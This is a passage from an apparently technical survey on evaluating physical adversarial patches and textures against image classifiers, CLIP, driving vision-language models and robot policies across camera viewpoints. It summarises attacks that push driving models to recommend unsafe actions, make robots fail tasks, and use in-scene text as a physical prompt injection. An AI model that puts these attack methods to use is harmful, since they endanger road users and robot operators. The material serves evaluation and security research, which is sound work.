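$$d(v) = \min_{s\in S}\, \arccos(n_v \cdot n_s)$$

where $n_v$ and $n_s$ are vectors of length one pointing from the object to the cameras. This is more accurate than comparing azimuths. At an elevation of 80 degrees, two cameras 90 degrees apart in azimuth are only 14 degrees apart in direction.

Splitting a set of views at random mostly tests interpolation, because most of the held-back views will lie between training views. To test extrapolation, an evaluator has to withhold a whole sector, such as all views from the left of the object or all views above 45 degrees of elevation. Plotting attack success rate (ASR) against $d(v)$, with separate curves for interpolated and extrapolated views, shows how fast the effect fades as $d(v)$ grows.

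The held-back views may also be harder or easier to attack than the training views. Training a second perturbation with the two sets swapped controls for this. Suppose one perturbation, trained on views from the left, succeeds 80% of the time from the left and 50% from the right. A second, trained on views from the right, succeeds 60% of the time from the left and 70% from the right. The gap between seen and unseen views is 30 points for the first perturbation and 10 for the second. Comparing the two perturbations from the same side gives a gap of 20 points on both the left and the right. The separate gaps differ because the left side is easier to attack.

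### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing single-view with multi-view optimisation is fair only if both have the same budget, which was not quite the case in *VIPA*. The amount of computation also differed, because *VIPA* rendered every training view at each of its 30 steps, producing 30 images for the single-view pattern and 540 for the 18-view one. This difference probably mattered little, since *VIPA* found no noticeable improvement from running more steps.

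A new viewpoint often comes with new content, distance or light. Xia and colleagues separated the effect of content by testing old and new content with old and new camera paths. To separate the effect of distance, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) filmed a person turning in circles 4 metres from the camera and calculated a success rate for each angle, then changed the distance and averaged the success rate over all angles. *VIPA* also kept distance almost constant. For one object, its 20 test cameras stood between 0.63 and 0.75 metres away, while their horizontal angles ranged from 57 degrees left to 47 degrees right.

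Yuan and Zhang varied nine camera properties one at a time, including azimuth, elevation, distance and zoom. This shows which changes weaken a patch, but it can miss the effect of changing several properties together, such as tilt and distance.

Light is easiest to control in a simulator. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) captures images of every attack, unaltered objects and objects with random noise from the same simulated camera positions and in the same weather. Outdoors, where the sun moves during a test, the evaluator can at least photograph the unaltered object and the control pattern from each position just before or after the perturbed one.

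### Many pictures of few objects

A test can easily include thousands of rendered pictures, but pictures of the same object are not independent evidence. A mug that is easy to disguise from 20 degrees will probably be easy to disguise from 25 degrees too, and its shape, colours and class are the same in every picture.

If any two pictures of the same object have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ pictures, with $m$ of each object, are worth only about

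$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *VIPA*'s comparison of different numbers of training views used three objects. Each success rate in it comes from 540 trials: three objects, 20 viewpoints, three classifiers and three settings of a strength threshold that barely changed the visible pattern. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, these trials carry as much information as about ten independent ones. More photographs of the same three objects would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $3/0.3 = 10$.

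Attack success varies widely between objects. In a separate *VIPA* test on five objects, the attack produced its chosen wrong answer 32.0% of the time on average, but only 18.3% of the time when it tried to get a wardrobe identified as a barrel. In *ALLUDE*, the kind of object predicted success better than the camera path, the weather, the detector or the attack algorithm did. Optimised textures hid the traffic light in all eight set-ups where the detector could otherwise find it, but hid the fire hydrant in none of ten.

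The evaluator should therefore calculate the view gap for each object, then estimate the uncertainty from how much the gaps vary between objects. Suppose five objects have gaps of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 43 points. The mean is 18, with a 95% margin of about 22 points either way, so the true average gap could be zero. If the evaluator instead renders each object from 100 seen and 100 unseen views and treats all 1,000 pictures as independent, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, and the average gap appears to be clearly above zero.

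This limits what some large tests can establish. Lian and colleagues generated 7,200 pictures per attack for their main comparison, but of only three objects. Liu and colleagues optimised their car attack on pictures that all use a single 3D mesh. Such data can describe one car in detail but provide little evidence about other cars. Yuan and Zhang's main tests are stronger in this respect because they use 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes.

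### AngleRoCL: averaging success over angle

*AngleRoCL* made success across angles its main measure. It studies patches drawn by a text-to-image model. The prompt asks for a stop sign with the wrong colour, shape, lettering or pattern, and the attack succeeds if a detector still reports a stop sign. The paper defines an angle-aware attack success rate:

$$\text{AASR} = \int_\Omega w(\theta)\,\text{ASR}(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad \int_\Omega w(\theta)\,d\theta = 1$$

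Here $\Omega$ is the range of angles and $w$ is the weight of each angle. With equal weights, AASR is the average height of the curve. An evaluator could instead give more weight to the viewing angles of a sign that are common for passing cars.

Asking the image model for a sign "detectable at multiple angles" made the patches less effective, so the researchers trained a new word for the prompt. The training used one detector's confidence, that of YOLOv5, in patches warped to nine horizontal angles (0, ±15, ±30, ±60 and ±75 degrees). They added the word to the prompts of two existing methods, NDDA and MAGIC. They generated each pair of patches, with and without the word, from the same random seed, so the word was the only difference in how the model made them.

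For the digital test, the researchers pasted 100 patches per method into street photographs at every degree from −90 to 90. For the main physical test, they printed 25 patches per method and photographed them by a road, from a fixed distance, at 15 angles from −70 to 70 degrees. They also tested ten printed patches per method at each of three sites. The table gives AASR averaged over five detectors.

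| Patches | Digital | Printed, main test | Printed, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 23.8% | 28.4% | 18.7% to 28.3% |
| NDDA with the new word | 36.0% | 51.8% | 38.4% to 46.7% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% | 15.4% to 25.2% |
| MAGIC with the new word | 32.5% | 65.9% | 55.3% to 69.1% |

The word helped in every column, and on detectors not used to train it. A conventional adversarial patch never succeeded when printed. This is good evidence that the word makes such patches work more often across a wide range of angles.

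AASR is weaker evidence about unseen angles because it pools them with the training angles. Five of the 15 angles in the printed test were training angles. The other ten were inside the training range, each within 10 degrees of a training angle, so the test involved no extrapolation. The digital test went beyond 75 degrees, but AASR combines those results with the rest. That test also used pasted patches, which Yuan and Zhang found misleading at steep angles. A separate experiment compared trained with untrained angles. Patches with directly optimised pixels did well at the trained angles and poorly at the others, while patches made with the new word stayed about equally effective.

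The digital and printed scores are not directly comparable either, because they cover different ranges of angles. A patch that always worked within 70 degrees of the front and never beyond that would score 100% on the printed range and 78% on the digital one. The researchers also chose the 25 printed pairs by hand, which may help explain why the word raised MAGIC's score by about a quarter in the digital test but nearly tripled it in print.

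AASR also does not separate stronger deception from patches that look more like genuine stop signs. The unmodified prompt, "a photo of a stop sign", scored higher than any of the altered prompts, as one would expect of a picture of a real stop sign. The new word was more similar to "red" than to any other colour or shape the researchers compared it with. It may therefore work partly by making the patches look more like real stop signs. Asking people whether they see a stop sign in each patch would help settle this.

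The training used one distance and only horizontal angles. In a separate test on patches without the new word, moving the camera back lowered the AASR from 51.7% to 20.4% for signs with the wrong shape, but raised it from 68.6% to 73.0% for signs with the wrong pattern, so a score measured across angles at one distance may not hold at another.

### REAP and the benchmarks that followed

REAP was an early attempt to test patches on a large scale under realistic conditions. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 road signs from 8,433 street photographs and simulated how a patch would look on each sign. A perspective transformation fits the patch to the sign, and a second step adjusts its contrast and brightness to match the light in the photograph. They checked the method on 11 real signs, photographing each with and without a printed patch in four scenes.

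One patch was made for each of 100 classes of sign, using five photographs, and tested on the other photographs. A 10-by-10-inch patch raised the share of signs that ordinary detectors missed or misclassified by only 11 to 18 percentage points. On a simpler version with 11 classes, a patch of the same size succeeded against Faster R-CNN 39% of the time, compared with 73% in the older kind of test, which pastes a synthetic sign onto a background. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 14 to 23 points, more than simplifying the perspective did.

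Each photograph in REAP shows its sign from whatever position the photographer took. Angle, distance, light and background all vary between photographs, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of viewpoint. Its strength is variety, since its thousands of signs are much closer to independent cases than renders of a single car are. Yuan and Zhang class REAP with benchmarks of real captures, although software adds the patches to its photographs.

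Later benchmarks controlled the camera but lost some of that variety. In 2024, Lian and colleagues used a driving simulator to test 23 attacks on 48 detectors from matched positions. In 2026, Yuan and Zhang used 3D reconstructions of real scenes, which let them move the camera freely around a fixed patch and check some of the results against photographs. *ALLUDE*, from the same year, added continuous camera paths. When it optimised a new texture for each set-up, the attack succeeded in 78% of set-ups with a fixed, raised camera and 20% of those with a camera flying over. Because *ALLUDE* optimised and tested each texture on the same path, these percentages show how hard each path is to attack, not how well a texture transfers to a new path.

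### Reading a claim of "robust to viewpoint"

- Which views did the optimiser use, and how far is each test view from the nearest of them?
- Do any test views lie outside the training range?
- How often does the model fail from each view on the unaltered object, and on the object with a matched, unoptimised pattern?
- Does the study show success as a curve over angle, with its weakest view, or only an average? What range does the average cover?
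- Did distance, light or content change along with the view?
- Did the single-view attack have the same budget and computation as the multi-view one?
- How many different objects did the test include, and does the margin of error reflect the differences between them?

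## Tests on CLIP, image classifiers and driving models

Few studies have tested a perturbation on a vision-language model from camera positions that the optimiser did not use. The most direct early comparison of single-view and multi-view noise used an ordinary image classifier instead.

### One noise pattern for five views

Ergezer and colleagues attacked MobileNetV2, a small network trained on ImageNet. Their five objects were a baseball, a dining table, a lemon, a shovel and a tractor. They computed the noise from five of the ten renders of each object and tested it on the other five. The light stayed in the same place relative to the camera, so no view fell into shadow.

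For the per-view noise, they used the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as FGSM. The shared noise also took just one step, so the main difference lies in the gradients. If $g_k$ is the gradient from view $k$, the two kinds of noise are roughly

$$\eta_k = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k), \qquad \eta_{\text{shared}} = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5)$$

Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the loss by 3 units in one view and lowers it by 1 unit in each of the other four. Noise trained only on the first view would brighten the pixel, but noise trained on all five views would darken it, because the five gradients add up to −1. The shared noise therefore misses the 3-unit increase in the first view, which is the largest available in any single view.

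The table shows the classifier's remaining confidence in the correct class, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. A noise level of 15 means 15% of the pixel value range.

| Noise level | Seen views, per-view noise | Seen views, shared noise | Unseen views, per-view noise | Unseen views, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
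| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The figures that Ergezer and colleagues call accuracies are probably average probabilities of the correct class. An accuracy measured on 25 pictures has to be a multiple of 0.04, and many of these figures are not.

The published mean confidence is 0.18 on seen views and 0.33 on unseen views for per-view noise, and 0.26 and 0.32 for shared noise. Sharing the noise cut the gap between seen and unseen views from 0.15 to 0.06, almost entirely because the shared noise did less harm on seen views, rather than more harm on unseen ones. These means include the clean pictures and two extreme noise levels, 30 and 50, at which both methods reduced the confidence to zero. Over the six levels in between, both kinds of noise left an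 average confidence of 0.38 on unseen views, while on seen views per-view noise left 0.15 and shared noise 0.27.

The average combines opposite results for weak and strong noise. At the three lowest levels, shared noise lowered confidence on unseen views by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for per-view noise. At 5%, 10% and 15%, per-view noise did more harm. The toy model of shared and view-specific gradients predicts that training on more views makes noise more effective on unseen ones. Because the model describes small changes, this prediction applies best to the lowest levels, where it held. At 15%, a pixel value can change by up to 38 out of 255, and random noise of that strength might also cause errors in a small classifier. Ergezer and colleagues did not test random noise.

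They also compared their method with iterative FGSM, which is normally stronger than the single-step version. The iterative attack barely worked at low levels. On seen views at level 0.5, it left a confidence of 0.65, compared with 0.13 for single-step FGSM. It may have had too few steps or too small a step size, so the shared noise's advantage over it is weak evidence for their method.

These results all come from 25 test pictures of five objects. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for *VIPA*, the 25 pictures are equivalent to about 11 independent pictures, far too few to distinguish 0.32 from 0.33. Because pixel noise doesn't follow the object, a pattern printed on the lemon might do better or worse.

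### CLIP and a scene built from altered photographs

Zeybey and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, and their noise ended up attached to an object, at least inside a 3D model. They used eight objects from CO3D, a public collection of everyday things photographed from many angles. A segmentation program marked the object in each photograph, and the attack altered only the marked pixels.

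The attack repeated the gradient step many times. It clipped the result to valid pixel values, but its formula sets no limit on the total change. It could stop early once the loss passed 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for the correct class. That loss is far higher than needed to change CLIP's answer, and the extra margin may have helped the noise persist through the next stage, when Gaussian splatting combined the photographs into one scene.

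CLIP's accuracy on the altered photographs was 2.1%. On images of the splat scene built from them, it was 12.5% from the same cameras and 35.4% from held-out ones, compared with 95.4% and 91.2% for scenes built from clean photographs. Building the scene therefore removed some of the effect, and moving the camera removed more.

The averages combine very different objects:

| Object | Clean scene, held-out cameras | Altered scene, training cameras | Altered scene, held-out cameras |
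|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 6 of 6 correct | 0% | 2 of 6 correct |
| Cake | 6 of 6 | 11.4% | 2 of 6 |
| Couch | 6 of 6 | 80.0% | 5 of 6 |
| Hairdryer | 5 of 6 | 0% | 1 of 6 |
| Fire hydrant | 6 of 6 | 8.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Motorcycle | 2 of 3 | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| Computer mouse | 4 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Suitcase | 6 of 6 | 0% | 0 of 6 |

The attack weakened most on the fire hydrant. CLIP recognised it in 8.5% of images from the training cameras and 83.3% from the held-out ones, where the attack's effect almost disappeared. CLIP had also been more confident about the hydrant than about any of the other seven objects, averaging 0.97 on clean photographs. Perhaps the weakened perturbation could not overcome so wide a margin. The suitcase and the mouse were never CLIP's top answer from either set of cameras. However, the suitcase was among its five most likely answers in two thirds of the held-out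 images, compared with a fifth of those from the training cameras, so the attack had weakened there too, though not enough to change the top answer.

The couch photographs contain two couches, and the segmentation program marked only one, so CLIP could always recognise the other. Accuracy on the couch differed by only 3 points between seen and unseen views because the attack mostly failed from both. Without the couch, accuracy under attack was 0% on the photographs, 2.8% at the training cameras and 28.5% at the held-out ones.

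The design held out six camera positions for each of eight objects, or 48 in total, but the published fractions only fit 44, with five for the mouse and three for the motorcycle. CLIP was right in 16 of the 44. The 95% margin is about 27 percentage points either way, based on how much the eight objects differ. It would be about 14 points if the images were independent, but they are not. The attack raised errors by 83 points at the training cameras and by 56 at the held-out ones. That gap of 27 points has a margin of about 24, also based on differences between objects. The attack probably loses some of its effect from unseen views, but the loss could be anywhere from very small to about 50 points.

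The held-out cameras were probably close to the training ones. The test held out 6 of 41 pictures, 5 of 39 and 3 of 24, which matches setting aside every eighth picture. If 41 photographs circle an object evenly, neighbouring cameras are about 9 degrees apart, and most held-out cameras have a training camera on each side. The test would then cover only interpolation over short distances. A perturbation on a surface should lose little of its effect over 9 degrees, since foreshortening barely changes, so something other than the geometry of the view must have weakened it.

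The most likely cause is that the noise was optimised separately for each photograph, so nothing made it consistent between neighbouring views. Splatting then had to fit one scene to 35 conflicting patterns. It can partly do this with colours that depend on viewing direction, so that a splat reproduces each photograph's noise from that photograph's camera position and a blend from positions in between. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as one that "operates solely in 2D". The attack therefore tests single-view noise that was fused afterwards, and its result should not count for or against joint multi-view optimisation. A joint test would compute one set of splat colours from CLIP's loss on all 35 cameras, as Lou and colleagues did with a car and an object detector, and compare it with the fused noise at equal visibility.

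Qiao and colleagues' study of a different attack offers some support for this explanation. The attack alters photographs so that the splat scene takes more time and computing resources to build. They split the pictures into coarse and fine detail and counted how many features a program could match between views. The attack reduced matches in fine detail much more than in coarse detail. Their defence filters fine detail out of the photographs before the scene is built and relies on splatting to blur any remaining inconsistent noise. This defence might also weaken Zeybey and colleagues' noise, but Qiao and colleagues measured image quality and the use of computing resources, not CLIP's answers.

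### A repainted car and a driving model

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* optimises one texture over many views and attacks a model that answers in text. The model, Dolphins, describes road scenes, predicts what other vehicles will do and says how the driver should act. The attack applies the texture to a car in the CARLA simulator.

The researchers collected 6,000 training pictures from 48 camera positions, which combined two distances (5 and 10 metres), three pitch angles (22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees) and eight compass directions. The loss compares Dolphins' internal features, rather than its written answers, for the repainted car and the original. It pushes these features apart in both the vision encoder and the projector, the small network that passes visual features to the language model. The loss doesn't use the user's question, so one texture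 can affect the answers to many questions.

The attack changed the planning answer in 78% of cases, the prediction in 56% and the scene description in 28%. RAUCA, the best of the earlier camouflage methods on average, changed them in 14%, 40% and 18% of cases. RAUCA was designed for object detectors, so its weaker result on a driving VLM is not surprising.

A random texture on the car scored 0% on all three tasks, which suggests that the optimisation accounts for the whole effect. The wording of the answers gives a less clear result. On a scale where the answers for the unaltered car score 1.0, the random texture lowered text similarity to 0.60 and the optimised texture lowered it to 0.41, so the random texture changed the wording about two thirds as much. When a language model graded the answers for meaning, the random texture lowered the grade by 1.8 points out of 10 and the optimised one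 by 5.7. The random texture seems to change how Dolphins phrases its answers, while the optimised texture more often changes the advice.

The success rates by distance, 78% at 5 metres and 56% at 10, are the same as those for planning and prediction, and it isn't clear which task the distance test measured. If half the test pictures came from each distance, the overall rate would be 67%, which matches none of the three task scores or their average of 54%. The decline with distance is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

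In early trials that used the three pitch angles equally, the attack often failed from the low camera angle of 22.5 degrees, so the researchers gave that angle three fifths of the training pictures. This raised average success over the three tasks from 45% to 50%, and adding cropped and rescaled pictures raised it to 54%. Even with the extra pictures, the attack was weakest at 22.5 degrees. The comparison shows that the balance of views matters, but not how much multi-view optimisation adds, because every version trained on all the pitch angles.

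The five distances and pitch angles tested were all used in training, and there is no separate result for a compass direction missing from the training set. The figures therefore measure how well the texture works over the range it was made for. A hold-out would have been easy to arrange, for instance by training at 45 and 67.5 degrees and testing at 22.5.

Lower camera angles would also be the most useful to test. A camera looking down at 22.5 degrees is about 1.9 metres above its target from 5 metres away, and 3.8 metres above it from 10 metres away. The windscreen camera of a following car looks down at less than 10 degrees. Views from ordinary traffic are therefore below the training range, and the attack was already weakening towards the lower end of that range.

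### Patches beside the road

A car's camera captures a fixed patch from a series of new positions as the car drives past, so driving tests could provide evidence about unseen views even without a formal split between training and test views. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested the driving VLMs Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in CARLA. They designed one patch, on a bus shelter, to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and another, on a billboard, to make it steer into a barrier.

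The models recommended the chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% in the baseline. The success rate depended on distance, and for Dolphins it peaked at 88.9% at 15 metres, then declined as the car came closer.

The optimisation used expectation over transformation, but the random changes only shifted the picture by up to 5 pixels and slightly varied its brightness and contrast. None simulated a tilted patch or a different distance. If the optimiser used only one camera position, success along the rest of the approach would be evidence of transfer to unseen views. Fernandez and colleagues don't report which positions it used, so readers can't tell which parts of the curve show unseen views.

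It is also doubtful that the patch's fine pattern caused the effect. The bus-shelter patch fills 5% to 7% of the picture's width at 10 metres, and so about 3% to 5% at 15. Dolphins takes pictures 336 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the whole frame to that size, the patch is only 11 to 16 pixels across at the distance where it worked best, about the size of one square on the encoder's grid, and most of the detail in its 512-pixel pattern is lost. The study did not test a plain poster with the same average colours, which would have been a valuable control.

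The highway figures are also inconsistent. The billboard is visible from 80 metres away, a distance that a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for seven frames at the stated interval of half a second, yet the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial and, for LeapVAD, an average of 7.8 successful frames in a row. It also describes the attack as failing beyond 30 metres, where most of those frames would have been taken. The general danger may still be real, but these results are a poor basis for estimating how success changes with viewpoint.

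In a follow-up by the same group, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found that patches made for one of the three models kept 73% to 91% of their success on the other two, so an attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. The camera approached the patch the same way for each model, so the result doesn't show whether patches work from new camera positions.

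Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, came closer to choosing views deliberately. Their method, ADvLM, adds the same pixel noise to every frame of a driving sequence but computes it mainly from a few key frames. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the one whose attention map, which shows the image regions the model weights most, least resembles the average of those already chosen. This avoids wasting computation on near-identical frames. With six key frames, the attack lowered the benchmark score of the Dolphins model by 9.64%. It lowered the score of DriveLM, which takes single images, by 16.97%. The frames left out of the optimisation could serve as unseen views, but these scores don't separate them from the key frames.

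### Captions from newly drawn viewpoints

The best evidence that a multi-view perturbation can affect a generative VLM from new positions is a side result in an older paper, *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) altered the texture, and slightly the shape, of 100 digital objects to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, averaging the loss over random viewpoints. They then gave BLIP, a captioning model, images of each object from three random viewpoints. Of the 300 captions, 97 (32.33%) named the chosen wrong object.

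The optimisation did not use BLIP, and a caption can be wrong in many ways without naming one particular object, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The test viewpoints were newly sampled from the same range as in training. There is no figure for BLIP on the training views, so the result can't be used to measure the difference between training and new viewpoints. It also can't show whether the attack failed on two thirds of the captions because of the viewpoint or because BLIP differs from the classifier.

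The same objects succeeded more often against Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. It reported the chosen wrong object in 76.94% of cases. This figure is harder to interpret because the pictures had a plain white background, and a detector given one object's name may mark the only thing in the picture. Testing the unaltered objects with the same prompts would show how often that happens.

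Huang and colleagues also had 20 of the objects printed, then filmed each one while circling it with a phone. The classifiers used in the optimisation gave the chosen answer in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the classifier and the background. This extends the result of Athalye and colleagues from two printed objects to 20, but both results are for classifiers.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies the camera angle in tests on generative models, but its attack is readable text placed in the scene, which the model may take for an instruction. It reports success rates above 80% in physical tests, including tests from several angles and distances, and finds that text has to be larger to work from farther away. Writing stays legible over a wide range of angles without being optimised for the camera. These tests show that a generative VLM can be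 misled from many positions, but a written instruction cannot overfit to a viewpoint as an optimised pattern can.

No published study seems to have optimised one perturbation over several camera views, applied it to CLIP or a generative VLM, and compared seen with held-out views. The table shows what five of the studies above included.

| Study | Model | Optimised jointly over camera views | Seen and held-out views compared | Unoptimised pattern as control |
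|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergezer and colleagues | MobileNetV2, a classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zeybey and colleagues | CLIP | No | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | BLIP | Yes | No | No |
| *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* | Dolphins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fernandez and colleagues, roadside patches | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Small image shifts only | No | No |

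So far, the expectation that multi-view optimisation makes perturbations more effective against VLMs from unseen viewpoints rests mostly on experiments with classifiers, detectors and video models. This expectation is reasonable because many VLMs use similar vision encoders, but the size of the benefit could be quite different.

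## Robot policies with fixed and moving cameras

A camera on a robot arm's wrist changes viewpoint every time the arm moves. It may start half a metre above a bowl and end just over the rim. Many robots also have a fixed camera that covers the whole table. An adversarial pattern on the bowl or the table has to mislead the robot from a long series of camera positions, most of which the optimiser never used.

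Errors can also build up. A VLA turns an image into a movement, the movement changes the next image, and so on until the task succeeds or time runs out. In Liu and colleagues' RefCloth experiments, π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, chose new movements about 22 times in a short simulated task and 59 times in a long one. If a perturbation had an independent 2% chance of ruining the task each time, 36% of the short tasks and 70% of the long ones would fail. Failure rates for whole tasks are therefore not comparable with success rates for single images.

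The same loop gives the robot chances to recover. In one trial with an adversarial tablecloth, π0.5 took 348 steps to finish a task that took 92 with a plain cloth, but the trial still counted as a success. The effect of an attack also depends on the direction of the error. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) repainted a plate to make π0.5 move its arm upward, and the success rate fell to 33%. A texture meant to push the arm downward left the success rate at 91%. They point out that the arm has to go down to reach objects anyway, though the downward texture also changed the arm's movements much less.

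A perturbation can change a robot's movements so that the robot no longer sees it. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised an object's texture to make a robot's movements deviate in any direction, and the robot missed its goal in only 15% of trials. When they optimised the texture to attract the robot, it missed in 82%. Their explanation is that a robot heading for the object keeps it in view, whereas a robot that merely swerves soon loses sight of it and recovers. The untargeted texture may also have been weaker, since it changed the robot's movements by less than a tenth as much on average.

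Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. OpenVLA uses only the fixed main camera. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, also uses a wrist camera, as do π0 and the newer π0.5.

### Optimising a texture over a whole task

Tex3D, the attack by Chen and colleagues, averages the loss over moments of the task as well as over views. For each moment $t$, it samples $M$ viewpoints and compares the robot's action with its action for the unaltered object from the same viewpoint:

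$$\max_c \sum_t w_t \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \pi(O_{t,m}(c)) - a^*_{t,m} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $c$ is the set of colours on the object, $O_{t,m}(c)$ the image from view $m$, $\pi$ the model and $a^*_{t,m}$ the action for the unaltered object. The weights $w_t$ are larger when the image's features change quickly or when that change speeds up or slows down. In one example, the weight was 0.90 at the moment of grasping and 0.20 at the start of the task. On OpenVLA, the attack made 88.1% of tasks fail with these weights, 82.1% with equal weights and 73.7% with random ones.

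LIBERO's simulator, MuJoCo, does not provide gradients for an object's colours. Chen and colleagues therefore render the scene in MuJoCo and only the object in a differentiable renderer, then paste the object into the scene. Both renderers use the same object pose, camera and lighting. The failure rate dropped to 65.8% without the geometric alignment and to 76.8% without the lighting alignment. Rendering the unaltered object this way changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 points, so pasting by itself does little harm.

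The texture has one adjustable colour at each vertex of the mesh, and the renderer blends the colours in between, so the texture can't contain detail finer than the mesh. Like other coarse patterns, it should overfit less to particular views, although Chen and colleagues introduced this design mainly to help the texture transfer between models.

Tex3D raised OpenVLA's average failure rate across the four suites from 24.1% to 88.1%, and π0.5's from 2.8% to 69.3%. Random noise on the object raised them only to 31.1% and 7.4%. A baseline optimised on a single frame reached a 69.0% failure rate on OpenVLA, but it lacked both the other views and the other moments of the task, so these main comparisons don't show how much the additional views contribute.

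Dai and colleagues instead optimised one texture for a plate or a bowl across all ten tasks in a suite, using images from all the model's cameras. They first adjusted the renderer's lighting separately for each camera until the unaltered object looked as it does in the simulator. The mean success rate over eight combinations of model, suite and object fell from 90.0% to 48.4%.

Their test images came from the same differentiable renderer as the training images, so they did not test the attack with a different renderer. They also did not hold out any camera positions for testing. The robot's movements produced new views during the tests, but these were mixed with views much like the training ones.

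### Flat patches and textured objects from new angles

Chen and colleagues compared Tex3D with a flat patch while changing the camera angle and the object's rotation and position. The flat patch made every task fail in the original set-up, but only 67.4% of tasks after the camera angle changed and 63.4% after the object rotated. With Tex3D, between 80.8% and 88.1% of tasks failed across all three kinds of change.

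This suggests that textures tolerate a new viewpoint better, but three things complicate the comparison:

- These are total failure rates. They include any tasks that the robot would have failed from the new camera angle anyway, and the LIBERO-Plus results mentioned earlier suggest that there could be many.
- The flat patch and the texture differ in how they were optimised as well as in their carriers.
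- The results do not separate camera angles inside the range sampled in training from angles beyond it.

Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed objects and tested them with a Franka robot arm and a single camera, running each task 100 times. With the objects shifted to different positions, the textured ones caused failure in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials. A flat patch caused failure in 40.8% to 50.8%, and one optimised by expectation over transformation, which trains the patch on varied conditions, in 49.8% to 56.6%. That training closed less than half of the gap between the flat patch and the textured objects. The tests moved the object rather than the camera, though moving either changes the viewpoint.

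Lee and colleagues compared the two carriers more cleanly by optimising a bottle and the top of a thin, flat box with the same renderer, loss and view-sampling method. The robot used a wrist camera and had to reach a soup can. The table shows how often it went to the adversarial object instead of the can. At 0°, the camera looked straight down.

| Viewing angle | Flat surface | Textured bottle |
|---|---|---|
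| 0° to 10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 20° to 30° | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 40° to 50° | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 60° to 70° | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70° to 90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The flat surface and the bottle were nearly equally effective from above, so the flat surface was not simply a weaker attack. At the steepest angles, the flat surface kept 15% of its initial effect and the bottle kept 44%. The bottle still lost more than half its effect, even though the optimisation covered a wide range of viewpoints.

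The policies in this study are small image networks built on older designs such as ResNet and VGG. They take no language instructions, so none of them is a VLA. The geometry of the comparison should also apply to VLAs, since a flat surface shrinks in the image in the same way for any model, but the percentages may differ.

Lee and colleagues also tested printed cubes and cylinders with a Fetch robot and a wrist camera. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so its margin of error is about 17 points. When other objects hid 40% to 70% of the adversarial object, the robot went to it in 37% to 43% of trials.

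A later test raises doubts about how widely Tex3D's results apply. Liu and colleagues used its published code to optimise a bowl's texture on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it had almost no effect on π0 and π0.5. In 160 trials with each bowl, π0 succeeded 148 times with the original bowl, 154 times with a bowl that had gone through the texturing process without any perturbation, and 151 times with the adversarial bowl. π0.5 succeeded 159, 159 and 158 times. Chen and colleagues had reported failure rates of 28% to 44% when they transferred textures from the original OpenVLA to the same two models. The tests used different source models and perhaps different versions of the target models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but transfer seems to depend heavily on such details.

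### Training from far to near

A wrist camera gets closer to its target during a task, so a texture has to work both from a distance, where fine detail is lost, and from close up. Lee and colleagues optimised for these distances in sequence, using short simulated runs that started 25 to 80 centimetres from the object. The starting positions were mostly distant at first and became closer over five stages. If the sampling covered that whole range, the average starting distance fell from about 72 to 33 centimetres.

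The robot went to the adversarial object in 80.4% of trials when the optimiser worked from far to near, 73.7% when it sampled all distances evenly, and 67.0% when it worked from near to far. Close views can add detail to a coarse pattern without destroying it, but distant views can blur fine detail that the optimiser has already found.

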